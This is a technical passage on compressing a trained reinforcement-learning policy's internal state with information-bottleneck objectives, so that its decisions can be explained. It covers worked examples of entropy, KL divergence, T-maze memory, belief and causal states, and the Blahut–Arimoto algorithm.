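# Compressing a neural policy's internal state with information-theoretic objectives

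## The policy, its internal state and the objective

A neural policy is a neural network that controls an agent by mapping what the agent has observed to a probability for each available action. To do this, the network computes an internal state, often hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a network with a memory carries part of that state from one step to the next. Compressing the internal state means fitting a much smaller code that still predicts the policy's decisions, so that people can inspect the code to learn what the policy keeps track of. Information theory provides measures of how much one quantity reveals about another, and with these measures the aim can be written as an objective that a computer can optimise.

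H is the internal state, A is the action the policy samples from its probabilities, and Z is the code, which an encoder computes only from H.

The purpose of Z is to make a policy's decisions easier to explain. *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining single decisions of trained policies, gives the example of a taxi agent that generally performs well but suddenly turns into a wall. An engineer can print every activation from that moment and still not know why the agent turned. A human driver might explain that the passenger wanted the station and that he mistook the wall for a side street. A good code would give the engineer an explanation about as short as the driver's.

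Researchers have tried to do this by sorting internal states into groups. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three works that cluster the internal states of a DQN, a network that learns to play Atari games by estimating how much each move is worth, and display the clusters to people. One team concluded from the movement between clusters that the network had learned a hierarchical grouping of game situations. But clustering needs a rule for when two internal states count as alike. The methods in this report treat two states as alike to the extent that the policy does the same thing in both.

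### Four tools, measured in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Textbooks write entropy as H(X), but here H already stands for the internal state. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability has an action entropy of 1 bit. If it goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, the entropy falls to 0.469 bits. An internal state with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits.

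The mutual information I(H;A) = Ent(A) − Ent(A|H) is the drop in the entropy of the action A from learning the internal state H. Suppose a policy has two equally likely internal states and goes left with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. An observer who cannot see the state has 1 bit of uncertainty about the action. Seeing the state reduces this to 0.469 bits, so I(H;A) is 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric and, as Strouse and Schwab (2016) point out in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship. Ordinary correlation typically assumes a linear relationship, which is unlikely to hold inside a neural network.

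The KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution q predicts outcomes that really follow another, p:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If we predict 50/50 for a policy that goes left 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.531 bits per decision. If we predict 90/10 for a policy that goes left half the time, it is 0.737 bits. Because swapping the distributions changes the value, the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that p allows.

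Since Z is derived from H alone, it cannot contain more information about the action than H does, so I(Z;A) ≤ I(H;A). This is the data-processing inequality. In the two-state policy, suppose Z indicates which state the policy is in but is wrong one time in ten. An observer of Z can then predict the action with probability 0.82 instead of 0.9, and the information about the action falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits. The inequality also puts a lower bound on the information in the variable being processed. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a method for making teams of learning agents interpretable, trains a small latent variable computed from the agents' concepts to reconstruct the state of the whole environment. The concepts must contain at least as much information about that state as the latent variable does, so training the reconstruction raises a lower bound on the information in the concepts.

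### The information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory describes the trade-off between the size of a code and the error it causes, but it requires a measure of error, and the choice of measure determines which errors count. The obvious measure for an internal state is how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from the code. This rewards keeping large activations whether or not the policy uses them. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) makes a similar point about images, where a rotation produces a huge error on many natural measures but often destroys nothing relevant.

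Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed letting a second variable define relevance. For a speech recording, that variable might be the transcript, or the speaker's identity if the task is to recognise speakers, and each calls for a different code of the same sound. With the internal state as the signal and the action as the relevant variable, their objective is to choose the encoder p(z|h) that minimises

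$$I(H;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;A).$$

The rate, I(H;Z), is the information that the code keeps about the internal state. Tishby and colleagues interpret it as dividing the internal states into roughly 2 to the power I(H;Z) groups. Real activations are continuous, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that a layer of a deterministic network can carry infinite information about a continuous input, whatever the weights. Practical codes therefore add noise or use a finite list of codewords.

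The weight β is the number of bits of rate that one bit of prediction offsets in the objective. At β = 0 the best code maps every internal state to a single codeword. As β grows without limit, the code keeps all the detail that helps predict the action. The single-codeword code remains optimal below β = 1, because the data-processing inequality also gives I(Z;A) ≤ I(H;Z), so the weighted prediction term cannot exceed the rate. The problem can also be written in constrained form, as minimizing the rate subject to I(Z;A) ≥ α.

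Some papers put the weight on the rate instead. In *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the weight corresponds to λ = 1/β, and a large value means strong compression.

### What the code loses

The second term of the objective has a concrete meaning for a policy. Write π(a|h) for the probability that the policy gives action a in internal state h, and p(a|z) for the best prediction someone can make from the codeword z. That prediction is the average of π(a|h) over the internal states that z stands for. The information lost by using the code is

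$$I(H;A) - I(Z;A) = \mathrm{Ent}(A|Z) - \mathrm{Ent}(A|H),$$

since Ent(A) cancels. Because Z depends only on H, learning Z on top of H changes nothing about the action, and both entropies become sums over the same joint probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A|Z) = -\sum_{h,z} p(h,z)\sum_a \pi(a|h)\log_2 p(a|z),$$

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A|H) = -\sum_{h,z} p(h,z)\sum_a \pi(a|h)\log_2 \pi(a|h).$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

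$$I(H;A) - I(Z;A) = \sum_{h,z} p(h,z)\; D\big(\pi(\cdot|h)\,\|\,p(\cdot|z)\big).$$

The lost information equals the average KL divergence between the policy's action distribution and the one predicted from the code. Stan Baggen states the general identity in an extended abstract in *Proceedings of Workshop AEW10*, edited by Chen and Vinck (2017). *Aggregated Learning* (2020) contains the matching equivalence for codes that compress several inputs at once, where requiring a minimum amount of information about the target is the same as capping the average divergence. Because I(H;A) is constant for a frozen policy, minimising the bottleneck objective is equivalent to minimising the rate plus β times the average divergence. This measure of error follows from the decision to preserve information about A and needs no separate justification.

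The identity holds when the decoder makes the best possible prediction from each codeword. If a fitted decoder predicts less well, the measured divergence exceeds the information lost.

Abel applied this objective to policies, asking how small a set of abstract states can support decisions like those of an expert demonstrator. He compressed the environment's states rather than a network's activations, to make learning easier. The same calculation applies to activations.

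### Four internal states

Suppose a policy has four equally likely internal states and goes left with probability 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. It goes left half the time, so Ent(A) is 1 bit. The first and last states leave no uncertainty about the action, and the middle two leave 0.469 bits each, so the average over all four is 0.234 bits. I(H;A) is therefore about 0.766 bits. Here is how many bits some codes for H use and how much of this information they keep.

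| Code | Rate, bits | Kept about A, bits | Lost, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One codeword for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.766 |
| Merge 1 with 0.9, and 0.1 with 0 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.052 |
| Merge 1 with 0.1, and 0.9 with 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.758 |
| Keep all four apart | 2 | 0.766 | 0 |

The sensible merge predicts left with probability 0.95 under one codeword and 0.05 under the other. We can check its loss against the identity. The divergence from the prediction of 0.95 is 0.074 bits for the state that always goes left and 0.030 bits for the state that goes left with probability 0.9. The other two states have the same divergences from their prediction, and the average is 0.052 bits.

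The first bit of the code provides 0.714 bits of predictive information, and the second adds 0.052. Among codes that assign each state to one codeword, the pairwise merge is best for β between about 1.4 and 19.3. A single codeword is best below that range, and the full 2-bit code is best above it. Encoders that assign states to codewords probabilistically can do slightly better at some values of β, and finding the true optimum requires an iterative procedure.

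An observer who bets on the policy's actions using the code's predictions falls behind one who sees H by an average of 0.052 bits per decision. Over a hundred decisions, this gap typically grows to odds of about 36 to 1. The code is good, but an observer could still tell it from the policy given enough decisions.

The average can also hide large errors in rare states. If the four action probabilities stay the same but the two decisive states occur 49% of the time each and the two hesitant ones 1% each, the same merge loses only 0.011 bits on average. But in the rare state where the policy goes right 10% of the time, the code predicts right with probability 0.002, and the divergence rises from 0.030 to 0.430 bits. If that hesitation sends the taxi into the wall, the code has erased what the engineer was looking for, even though its average loss is lower than before. Any bottleneck result therefore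 depends on the distribution of states used for the average. Abel uses the distribution that the demonstrator's own behaviour produces, which is natural but still gives rare failures little weight.

### Sufficient and minimal codes

A code Z is sufficient for the action A if it keeps all the information that the internal state H has about A (I(Z;A) = I(H;A)). Keeping all of H is always sufficient, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note, so a second condition, minimality, is needed. A sufficient code is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient code. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) describes the minimal sufficient code as the coarsest grouping that still loses no information about the action.

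For a policy, the identity shows that this grouping puts states under one codeword only if they have exactly the same action probabilities, since an average of divergences is zero only if every divergence is zero. Suppose each of the four states above came in two versions, one where the passengers wear red coats and one where they wear blue, with no effect on the decision. Encoding H would then take 3 bits. Dropping the coat color would save one bit without changing the action probabilities, but going from 2 bits to 1 would raise the average divergence by 0.052. For a deterministic policy, one codeword per action is enough, but Abel points out that this fails when the policy is stochastic.

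The minimal sufficient code for the next action is the list of action probabilities, up to relabeling. These are already available as the policy's output. The engineer can see from them that the taxi was likely to turn, but not what the policy took the wall to be. This is a good reason to require the code to predict more than the next action.

### Fitting a code afterwards, or building it in

In a post-hoc bottleneck, the policy is already trained and stays frozen. The encoder takes H as input, but the policy doesn't use Z to choose actions, so its behavior doesn't change. Its decisions therefore give the loss a fixed reference point. Everything above describes this case.

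A built-in bottleneck trains the code Z together with a policy that acts on it. If Z is the only route from the internal state H to the action A, the data-processing inequality gives I(H;A) ≤ I(H;Z), so the rate I(H;Z) limits how much the internal state can influence the action. If left and right are equally likely, for example, a rate of half a bit is too low for the state to determine which one the agent takes. The code is sufficient by construction because the policy acts only on Z, but compression can lower the agent's reward, and training produces a different policy than it would without the bottleneck.

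The method of Gu and colleagues is of this type, except that the policy also sees the current state directly. An encoder compresses the early steps of an episode into a code for hidden conditions, such as the mass of the pole that a cart has to balance, and the policy chooses its action from that code and the current state. They wanted a policy that copes with changed conditions, and on standard control tasks theirs matched or beat the alternatives they tried. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) covers a wider family of networks designed to be readable from the start, including policies expressed as explicit rules.

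The built-in route doesn't explain a policy that already exists, because it describes a different policy. Surrogates, which are simpler policies that imitate the original, have the same problem. They are easier to understand but perform less well, according to *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). A post-hoc code applies to the existing policy itself, but it can pick up information in H that the policy never uses.

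### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the decisions predicted from the code match the policy's own. The average KL divergence between them measures it, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* uses the phrase "loss of fidelity" for a difference of two mutual informations of this kind. A cruder measure is how often the most likely action predicted from the code is also the policy's most likely action. The pairwise merge is perfect by this measure because the two actions match in all four states, so a reported fidelity is hard to interpret unless the measure is stated.

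Faithfulness is a stronger property than fidelity. A code is faithful if its factors, the separate components meant to represent things the policy tracks, play the role in the policy's computation that the explanation gives them. *STACHE* explains decisions by searching for the nearby situations in which the policy's choice stays the same, without access to the network's weights, and claims 100% fidelity. That claim is about what the policy does, so it could be entirely correct for two networks that reach the same decisions in different ways.

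*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the problem. The method trains a decision tree to imitate a policy and infers the agent's likely intent from the tests the tree applies, although a tree does not explicitly model causes. In one case, a search-and-rescue engineer could have reached the same state either by clearing rubble or by exploring rooms, and an observer cannot determine which from the state alone.

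Mutual information has the same limitation. Suppose the taxi's internal state has one component for "passenger aboard" and another for "meter running", the two agree in every recorded trip, and the policy uses only the passenger component. A code that keeps the meter component has the same rate, the same I(Z;A) and the same divergence as one that keeps the passenger component, so the bottleneck objective scores both equally. Yet the explanation "it turns when the meter is running" is false, because switching the meter component alone would not change the action. Detecting this error from the recorded decisions is impossible; it requires such an intervention, or a trip on which the two components differ because the driver forgot the meter.

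## What the code must predict

A code that predicts only the next action reveals nothing beyond the policy's own output. Choosing a different target produces a different code from the same internal state, and every choice discards some of the information in that state.

### Five possible targets

The narrowest target is the policy's most likely action. Its minimal code gives one codeword to all internal states with the same top choice, so a state in which a taxi turns right with probability 0.51 gets the same codeword as one in which it turns right with probability 0.99. Targeting the whole action distribution keeps these states apart, as in the earlier four-state example.

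Neither code records how much reward is at stake. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. A code that predicts value separates a small fare from a large one even if the taxi drives both passengers the same way. But it can also merge a state where the taxi should turn left with one where it should turn right, if both have the same value. A code avoids this if it predicts a separate value for each available action. The Q-function gives these values, and Q* is the Q-function of the best possible policy.

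The immediate reward is a poor target on its own. If a taxi earns money only at the drop-off, a code that predicts only the next reward merges almost all the states in the trip.

A code that must predict future observations or internal states keeps everything predictable, including the bus on the other side of the road, and drops only noise. It also keeps the colour of the passengers' coats, which a code for predicting actions drops, because a coat that is red now will still be red a moment later.

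Before choosing a target, a designer can also measure how much information a network's features contain about each candidate. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this for actions, rewards, values and observations, in networks that choose actions and networks that estimate value.

### Objectives that lose what a good policy needs

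Predicting the future can be formalised in several ways, some safer than others. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) analysed three of them in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*. Their code Z compresses the environment's state S, which the agent sees in full, rather than a policy's activations. They call a code Q*-sufficient if any two states with the same code have the same Q* for every action, under every reward function in a given set. A weaker property, π*-sufficiency, requires only that the two states have the same optimal action probabilities. They care about the stronger property because an agent may fail to learn the best policy from a code that can represent it. The weaker property is closer to what is needed to explain a policy that is already trained.

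The three objectives, each to be maximised, are

$$J_{\text{fwd}} = I(Z_{t+1};\, Z_t, A_t),$$

$$J_{\text{state}} = I(Z_{t+k};\, Z_t),$$

$$J_{\text{inv}} = I(A_t;\, Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t).$$

The forward objective J_fwd measures how well the present code and action predict the next code. The state-only objective J_state leaves out the action. The inverse objective J_inv measures how much better the present code and a later code together predict the action between them than the present code does alone.

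Rakelly and colleagues prove that the forward objective is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. When the objective is at its maximum, the code predicts the next state as well as the full current state does. The present can influence later rewards only through the next state, so a code that dropped something relevant to later rewards would also have dropped something about the next state, and the objective would be below its maximum. The proof assumes that the data cover every state, and it fails if the reward depends on the action. For example, if a light changes at random at every step and the agent is rewarded only for pressing a button that matches it, the light predicts nothing about the next state. A forward code may therefore drop the light, although a good policy needs it at every step.

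The state-only objective fails in an environment with four states. From s0 and s3 the agent can move to s1 or s2, and from there back to s0 or s3. Only s2 gives a reward, and the agent must take opposite actions to reach it from s0 and s3. If the agent picks its two actions at random, all four states are equally common, and the present state gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the next. Merging s0 with s3 lowers the entropy of the next code to 1.5 bits and the remaining uncertainty to 0.5 bits, so the information is still 1 bit and the merged code maximises the objective. But the best policy on that code earns only half the optimal return. The merge does lower the forward objective, from 2 bits to 1.

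The inverse objective has a different weakness, since it allows the code to leave out whatever the agent does not control. In the counterexample, two states need opposite actions to reach a reward. Even when they share a codeword, the action can still be identified from the codes before and after it. The merged code again earns half the optimal return. Also requiring the code to predict the immediate reward does not help, because that reward is the same in both states.

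To test whether this matters in practice, Rakelly and colleagues used a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained image encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on the resulting codes. The inverse code did not capture the fruit's position precisely, and its agents learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. In a variant where the paddle has a gripper that must be open, the state-only code predicted the gripper's state at about chance level. One action sets the gripper completely, so the present code contains no information about its later state. The forward code worked in both games, and the differences grew when random coloured circles filled the background. These are small games, but the codes failed in the ways the theory predicts.

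The inverse objective has another defect when used to explain a trained policy. If the policy is deterministic and Z already reveals the action, a later code adds no information about it, so J_inv is zero. A code that omits the reason for the action and records only its result scores higher.

### Sufficient for the best policy, or for this one

Gu and colleagues use an encoder to infer hidden conditions, such as a pole's mass, from the early steps of an episode. They distinguish between identifying the condition and acting well in it. A code Z is observation-sufficient if it keeps all the information about the hidden condition C that the early steps O contain, so that I(C;Z) = I(C;O). It is weakly control-sufficient if some policy that uses the code reaches the best return possible with C known. It is strongly control-sufficient if the optimal values given the code equal the optimal values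 given C, for every condition that could have produced the code.

Observation sufficiency does not imply strong control sufficiency. In the counterexample, one of two actions gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, a hidden condition determines which, and the agent sees a signal of that condition that is correct with probability p. Even with a code that keeps everything the signal reveals, the agent's expected reward is at most |2p − 1|, or 0.8 if p is 0.9, while an agent that knew the condition would get 1. The difference is due to information missing from the observation, not to compression.

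Gu and colleagues also claim the reverse, that strong control sufficiency implies observation sufficiency. Their proof assumes that two conditions with different dynamics differ in some optimal value, which may not be true. If a clock pendulum swings faster in one condition but has no effect on the task, a code can ignore it without losing value. Their main theorem states that observation sufficiency and weak control sufficiency together imply strong control sufficiency, provided that the early steps identify the condition without error. Under those assumptions the code also identifies the condition exactly, so it keeps every detail of the condition, including those irrelevant to the task.

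Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, drops the identification requirement and requires the code to determine only the best action. For fixed payoffs, the coarsest code that never changes the decision merges two internal states exactly when they have the same optimal action. If optimal actions are unique, this code's rate is the entropy of the optimal action.

When some loss is acceptable, Walsh replaces the KL divergence with regret, the payoff lost by not taking the best action, and looks for the smallest rate that keeps average regret below a limit. In one example, a system is 90% confident in two equally common situations, but in one of them its evidence comes from a fragile source. Acting has a payoff of 0.50 with good evidence and −0.10 with fragile evidence, while checking first has a payoff of 0.35 either way. A code that keeps only the confidence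 gets an average payoff of at most 0.35, compared with 0.425 for a code that separates the two situations. The results are purely mathematical and cover finite sets of states and actions and a single decision. Walsh leaves open the case in which the code also updates a memory.

All these criteria compare the code with the best policy, but an explanation describes the actual policy. If the taxi turns into a wall, a code built to preserve the best action would not record that turn. Walsh's merging rule still works if the policy's own action replaces the optimal one, because the proof needs only one designated action per state. Regret is harder to adapt. It gives little weight to mistakes that lose little reward, so a code with almost no regret could omit a systematic habit of the policy.

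### A cue, a corridor and a junction

A T-maze shows what goes wrong when the policy has a memory. An agent sees a cue at the start that points up or down with equal probability. It then walks along a corridor that looks the same throughout, reaches a recognisable junction, and must turn the way the cue pointed to find a treasure. Suppose the policy always succeeds by moving forward nine times and then turning.

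The minimal code for the present action has three codewords: forward, up and down. They occur 90%, 5% and 5% of the time, so the rate is 0.569 bits. The code predicts every action correctly, so its average divergence from the policy is zero. At the junction, the encoder reads the internal state H, which still contains the cue, and outputs the correct turn. But a person reading the code sees only "forward" nine times and then "up", with no sign of what determined the turn.

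The failure appears in behaviour when the code has to work as the memory. After nine steps of "forward", the code contains no information about which way the cue pointed, so the policy guesses the turn and is wrong half the time. The divergence at that step is 1 bit, but the average over ten decisions is 0.1 bits, and with fifty forward moves it would be about 0.02. The average divergence can therefore be low even though the policy misses half its treasures.

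An agent whose code predicts the value of every action still has to guess at the turn. The discount makes the treasure worth more the closer the agent gets, so the code distinguishes all nine places in the corridor. But it does not distinguish the cues before the junction, because a treasure above is worth as much as a treasure below. The code has 11 codewords and a rate of 3.42 bits.

### The code must predict its own next value

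The missing requirement comes from asking when a code can replace the internal state completely. A policy with memory computes its next internal state from the present one, its action and the next observation O. For the code to do the same, there must be an update rule u with

$$z_{t+1} = u(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the code also gives the right action probabilities at every step, and its first codeword is the one the encoder assigns to the policy's first internal state. If the codeword matches the encoder's output at step t, the action probabilities match too, and the update rule gives the encoder's output at step t + 1, whatever action and observation come in between. By induction, the code and the policy have the same action probabilities after every history. Since the environment responds only to actions, complete episodes also have the same probabilities.

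For an encoder that assigns each internal state to one codeword, the update rule exists exactly when

$$I(H_t;\, Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t, O_{t+1}) = 0.$$

The quantity on the left is the information about the next codeword that the internal state has and the code lacks. For the three-codeword code, it is 1 bit on arrival at the junction and zero elsewhere. Splitting "forward" into an up version and a down version at the ninth step removes that bit, but then the code at the eighth step cannot predict which version comes next, so the split has to be extended back step by step to the cue. The resulting code has four codewords and a rate of 1.469 bits. The additional 0.9 bits come from carrying the cue's one bit for nine of the ten decisions.

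| The code must predict | Codewords | Rate, bits | Correct turns with the code as the only memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present action | 3 | 0.57 | half |
| Value of every action | 11 | 3.42 | half |
| Present action and its own next codeword | 4 | 1.47 | all |
| Value of every action and its own next codeword | 20 | 4.32 | all |

The own-next-value condition is useless without another target. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, point out that a code with one constant value predicts itself perfectly. They combine self-prediction with predicting the reward, or with learning Q*. The second combination makes the first redundant. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so a code that predicts Q* and its own next value also determines the reward:

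$$r(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big],$$

where γ is the discount and z′ the next code.

Ni and colleagues' version of self-prediction leaves out the next observation. The code and action must give the right probabilities for the next codeword, and they assume separately that an update rule exists. That assumption is needed because a code can give the right probabilities without having an update rule. Suppose the internal state holds a random bit, the next observation is another random bit, and the next codeword records whether the two agree. A code without the stored bit still gives the right probabilities, 50/50, but it cannot determine the next codeword from the observation.

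### Belief states and causal states

Theories of decision-making under partial information include two codes that come with an update rule. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) uses the general term "information state" for a summary that the agent updates from its previous value, the last action and the new observation.

The standard example is the belief state, the probability of each possible hidden state of the environment given everything seen and done so far. Let T(s′|s,a) be the probability of moving from hidden state s to s′ after action a, and let q(o|s) be the probability of observing o in state s. The belief b becomes

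$$b'(s') = \frac{q(o'|s')\sum_s T(s'|s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{x} q(o'|x)\sum_s T(x|s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

The sum over s uses the environment's dynamics to move the old belief forward one step, and the factor q(o′|s′) gives more weight to hidden states that make the new observation likely. In the T-maze, the belief immediately puts all its probability on one place and one cue. If the cue were right only 90% of the time, the agent would walk the whole corridor with a belief of 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other.

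The belief is sufficient for acting optimally, but it has drawbacks as a target for explaining a policy. Computing it requires a model of the environment, and it includes every hidden variable, even those irrelevant to the task. It may also leave out something a trained policy depends on. For example, if a badly trained agent turns upward whenever it has bumped into a wall, it can act differently after two histories that give the same belief.

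Causal states need no list of hidden variables. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, take the definition from computational mechanics, a field that studies the structure of random processes. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows:

$$y_{\le t} \sim y'_{\le t} \iff P(Y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t}) = P(Y_{>t}\mid y'_{\le t}),$$

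where Y is the sequence of observations and actions. This is the coarsest grouping of histories that loses nothing about the future, and the next action and observation determine the next causal state. Zhang and colleagues approximate such states with recurrent networks that they train to predict the next observation. The number of causal states can be infinite, for example in environments with continuous states.

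In the T-maze, belief states and causal states both have 20 values, one for each place and cue. Causal states keep the place because it predicts when the junction will appear, but the policy does not need this information. Most of these states become unnecessary if we treat two histories as equivalent when the policy would respond with the same action probabilities to every possible sequence of later observations. This definition recovers the code with four codewords, which describes the policy's memory rather than the maze and is the natural target for an explanation.

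### What recurrent networks keep during training

The belief depends only on the task, so researchers can check whether a network computes it without being trained to. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst tested this on two kinds of task in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022). Their T-mazes had corridors of length 50 and 100, and in one version of the shorter maze the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time. In Mountain Hike, the agent sees only a noisy reading of its altitude and has to reach the top by a high route. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing.

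They trained five recurrent architectures to estimate the Q-function: the long short-term memory (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the minimal gated unit (MGU) and two versions of the bistable recurrent cell (BRC and nBRC), whose units can hold a value for a long time. During training they used a neural estimator to measure the mutual information between each network's memory and the belief. They computed the belief exactly in the T-mazes and approximated it with samples in the hikes.

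Return rose with information about the belief in every task. The linear correlation was 0.82 in the 50-step maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four settings. The LSTM had low information and low returns in several tasks, and the GRU fell behind in the 100-step maze. In the 50-step maze, no network with less than 5 bits of information reached the maximum return. The best ones had about 6.5 bits, close to the 6.67 bits needed to identify one of the maze's 102 states.

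Passing the 5-bit threshold doesn't show that a network remembers the cue. The maze has 51 places and two cues, so the place alone accounts for 5.67 bits. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the cue would pass and still choose the wrong turn half the time. Networks at 6.5 bits must also hold most of the cue. Their stored position probably reflects the training target, because the value of walking forward depends on the distance to the treasure. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating Q generally takes a richer memory than acting optimally does.

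The experiments also included variables that have nothing to do with the task, which drift at random and which the agent observes with noise. As the GRU trained, in both the maze and the hike, its memory came to hold more information about the relevant beliefs and less about the irrelevant ones, even though the training loss had no compression term. But with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the memory still held more information about them than about the agent's position and cue, because random drift has so much entropy. A code trained to reconstruct this memory could therefore use most of its bits on noise. The memory also kept changing long after the agent had reached the best possible return.

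Repetitive motion can inflate such measurements. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) measured the information between a robot agent's code and the true state in two tasks. In the Baoding task, the information roughly followed performance, and an agent that also learned to predict its next code had nearly three times as much as the basic agent. In the Bounce task, the basic agent had the most information, which the paper attributes to the repetitive motion of trapping the ball.

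Researchers have also begun to look for beliefs in language models that act as agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recover the agent's position in a grid world, whether it holds a key, and the status of a door. It multiplies the three predictions and removes impossible combinations to get a belief over the whole task state. The study also asks the model about these features directly, but uses only the probes to compute the gap between belief and action. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) instead builds a belief into the policy, replacing the recurrent memory it reads with an estimate of the situation and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. People can tell which part of the memory holds the estimate and which holds the uncertainty, but only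 in policies trained with this design.

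## Exact trade-off curves for small policies

If a policy has few enough internal states to list, a short loop over tables of probabilities can find a compressed code for them. The states can also be recorded activations, with each recording counted as one state. The loop works for any fixed target with finitely many values, and the simplest target is the next action.

### Three updates in a loop

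Tishby and colleagues showed that an optimal code satisfies three equations at once:

$$p(z|h) = \frac{p(z)}{N(h)}\, 2^{-\beta D(\pi(\cdot|h)\,\|\,p(\cdot|z))}$$

$$p(z) = \sum_h p(h)\,p(z|h)$$

$$p(a|z) = \sum_h p(h|z)\,\pi(a|h)$$

The first equation gives the probability of assigning each state to each codeword. This probability is higher when the codeword is common and predicts actions similar to the state's own, and N(h) normalizes the probabilities. The second equation gives the frequency of each codeword. The third gives the actions a codeword predicts, averaged over the states that share it. The base is 2 because D is in bits.

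The algorithm starts from an encoder and applies the equations in turn until nothing changes. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) gives pseudocode for it under the name Blahut–Arimoto, after Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who published the original versions in 1972. Each update minimises the objective over one table while holding the other two fixed, so the objective never rises. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) states that the loop converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best code.

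The first equation uses the internal state only through its action probabilities, so for this target the method needs only the policy's output in each state and how often each state occurs.

The four equally likely states from earlier go left with probability 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The starting code pairs the first two and the last two, so its codewords are equally common and predict left with probability 0.95 and 0.05. The second state has a divergence of 0.030 bits from the first codeword and 3.428 bits from the second. With β = 2, the difference multiplied by β is 6.80 bits, so the second state is 2^6.80 ≈ 111 times as likely to be assigned to the first codeword as to the second. It therefore stays with the first codeword with probability 111/112 ≈ 0.991, and the state that always goes left stays with probability 0.997. By symmetry the codewords remain equally common, and the first now predicts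 left with probability 0.945 instead of 0.95.

Further rounds change little, and the loop settles at a prediction of 0.944. The rate has fallen from 1 bit to 0.940 bits, and the information kept about the action has fallen from 0.714 bits to 0.688 bits. The objective, I(H;Z) − 2 I(Z;A), has improved from −0.427 to −0.437.

If all the codewords start out identical, the updates leave them identical for any β, even where a better code exists. The updates can also fail when an action has zero probability. A codeword that contains only the always-left state gives no probability to going right, so its divergence from the 0.9 state is infinite and that state can never be assigned to it. Abel warns that such infinities make the updates useless, and in his experiments he gives the policy a small chance of taking a random action in every state.

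### When one codeword stops being enough

By the data-processing inequality, a single codeword is optimal for any policy when β is at most 1. In the four-state example, it stays optimal for slightly larger β, because every other code keeps less information about the action than about the internal state. Suppose the encoder sends the four states to the first of two codewords with probabilities 0.55, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.45. This code has a rate of 0.0059 bits and keeps 0.0049 bits about the action, or 0.82 bits per bit of rate. No code for this policy has a higher ratio, so the objective can fall below zero only when β exceeds 1/0.82, or about 1.22.

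The 0.82 is the average of (2π(left|h) − 1)² over the four states, (1 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 1)/4. Near the constant code, each round of the loop multiplies the difference between the two codewords by about 0.82β, so the difference shrinks to zero when β is below 1.22 and grows until the codewords are clearly distinct when β is above 1.22.

Here is the best code at several values of β.

| β | Rate, bits | Kept about A, bits | Probability of left under the first codeword |
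|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Most of the change happens between β = 1.22 and β = 2. The code then remains almost exactly the pairing until about β = 13.5, when the two decisive states begin to get their own codewords.

A low rate doesn't mean a shorter explanation. At β = 1.3 the code still has two codewords, but the encoder assigns the wrong one to the always-left state 12% of the time and to the 0.9 state 17% of the time. This randomness lowers the rate but makes the code harder to read. Strouse and Schwab's deterministic bottleneck avoids this randomness by penalizing the entropy of the code, Ent(Z), instead of I(H;Z). The encoder then assigns each state to the single codeword with the highest log₂ p(z) − βD.

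### Rate–distortion theory

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory is the older problem that Blahut and Arimoto solved. Someone chooses a measure d(h,z) of the damage done when codeword z stands for signal h, and asks for the smallest rate that keeps the average damage below a limit D:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(z|h)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(h,z)]\,\le\, D} I(H;Z).$$

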